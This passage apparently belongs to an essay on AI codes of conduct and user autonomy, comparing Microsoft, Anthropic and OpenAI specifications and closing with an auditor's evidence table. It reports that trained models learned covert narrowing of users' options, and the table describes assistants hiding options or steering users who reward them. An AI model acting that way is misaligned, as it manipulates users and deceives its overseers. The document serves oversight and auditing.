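One of the absolute constraints prohibits harmful manipulation at scale, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). This prohibition fits both non-domination and autonomy of process. It is unclear whether it covers a mild push given to a million users every evening.

Microsoft also wants its models to discourage excessive dependence and emotional attachment, which would make it easier for users to leave. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes an evaluation programme that covers 15 behaviours, including support for human autonomy. Evaluators break each behaviour into smaller features and score a model's response on them. One scenario tests whether a model refuses to make a high-stakes personal decision for a user.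 Like the ratings of separate Claude conversations, this method is better suited to detecting a single bad answer than a slow drift.

Microsoft acknowledges that the behaviours can conflict and that researchers haven't settled how to measure human wellbeing. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft used its consultation to ask where the draft's language is "too loose to evaluate". In Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says the open questions include whether AI should respect a user's boundaries and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state. Mara's lock on the videos raises the question of boundaries, and her request to want less of everything may raise both questions.

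Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* helps with deciding when to write a rule at all. Anthropic generally prefers to cultivate good values and judgment in its model Claude, because rigid rules can fail in unforeseen situations. It thinks firm rules make most sense when mistakes would have severe consequences, when judgment may not be reliable enough, or when people would have an incentive to manipulate the model if it had no firm commitment.

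This passage helps decide which parts of Mara's specification should be rules, though it doesn't express any of the four conceptions. If training rewards covert narrowing, judgment is a poor safeguard against it, because the same training shapes the judgment. This happened in the models that Williams and colleagues trained. So a ban on hiding and misdescribing options should be a rule. Whether Mara sounds more like a Stoic or like someone who needs a doctor should be left to judgment.

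None of the three companies presents its document as proof of how its models behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic says Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. According to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*, Microsoft calls its code a "north star" and hasn't yet trained any models on it.

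### What an auditor should ask for

An auditor therefore needs evidence about the system as well as the specification, and users' ratings can't supply it.

| Requirement | Evidence to demand | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| The score doesn't reward narrowing | The full scoring formula, its weights and every reward signal used in training, plus a test that removes desires from simulated users and changes nothing else | The score rises when the desires disappear |
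| Users can find what is open to them | The log of dropped options, and answers to the same questions with memory on and off | An open option vanishes when the assistant uses a stored note, or the log gives no reason for dropping it |
| The assistant uses only accepted kinds of influence | What each user accepted before starting, and the same user's conversations over several months | The assistant uses a method she ruled out, or the operator relaxed the rules because of answers she gave after months of use |
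| The assistant helps users who ask to want less | A sample of requests, with the conversations before and after each one | The assistant ignores requests, prompts them itself, or carries on after the user says stop |
| Hidden options stay under the user's control | The list of what each user has hidden, and tests of whether the lock opens after the notice she chose | The assistant hides more than she named, or the operator changes the notice period |
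| The operator's power has a check | A record of every change to the weights and who approved it, and the terms of the auditor's appointment | A change took effect before anyone outside the company could block it, or the operator can cancel the audit |
| Desires haven't narrowed covertly overall | A randomised trial with an unexposed group and a baseline published before launch | Users lose more interests than the unexposed group, and neither requests nor accurate information explain the difference |
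| No small group gets worse treatment | Trial results and conversation samples for kinds of user chosen in advance | The average looks fine, but the assistant steers the few users who reward it for doing so |

An auditor with little time should start with the scoring formula. The trial takes months, but an auditor can use the formula to calculate the narrowing incentive in an afternoon, before the assistant has changed what anyone wants. If the operator refuses to show the formula, the auditor should record that the operator's power over users has no effective check.
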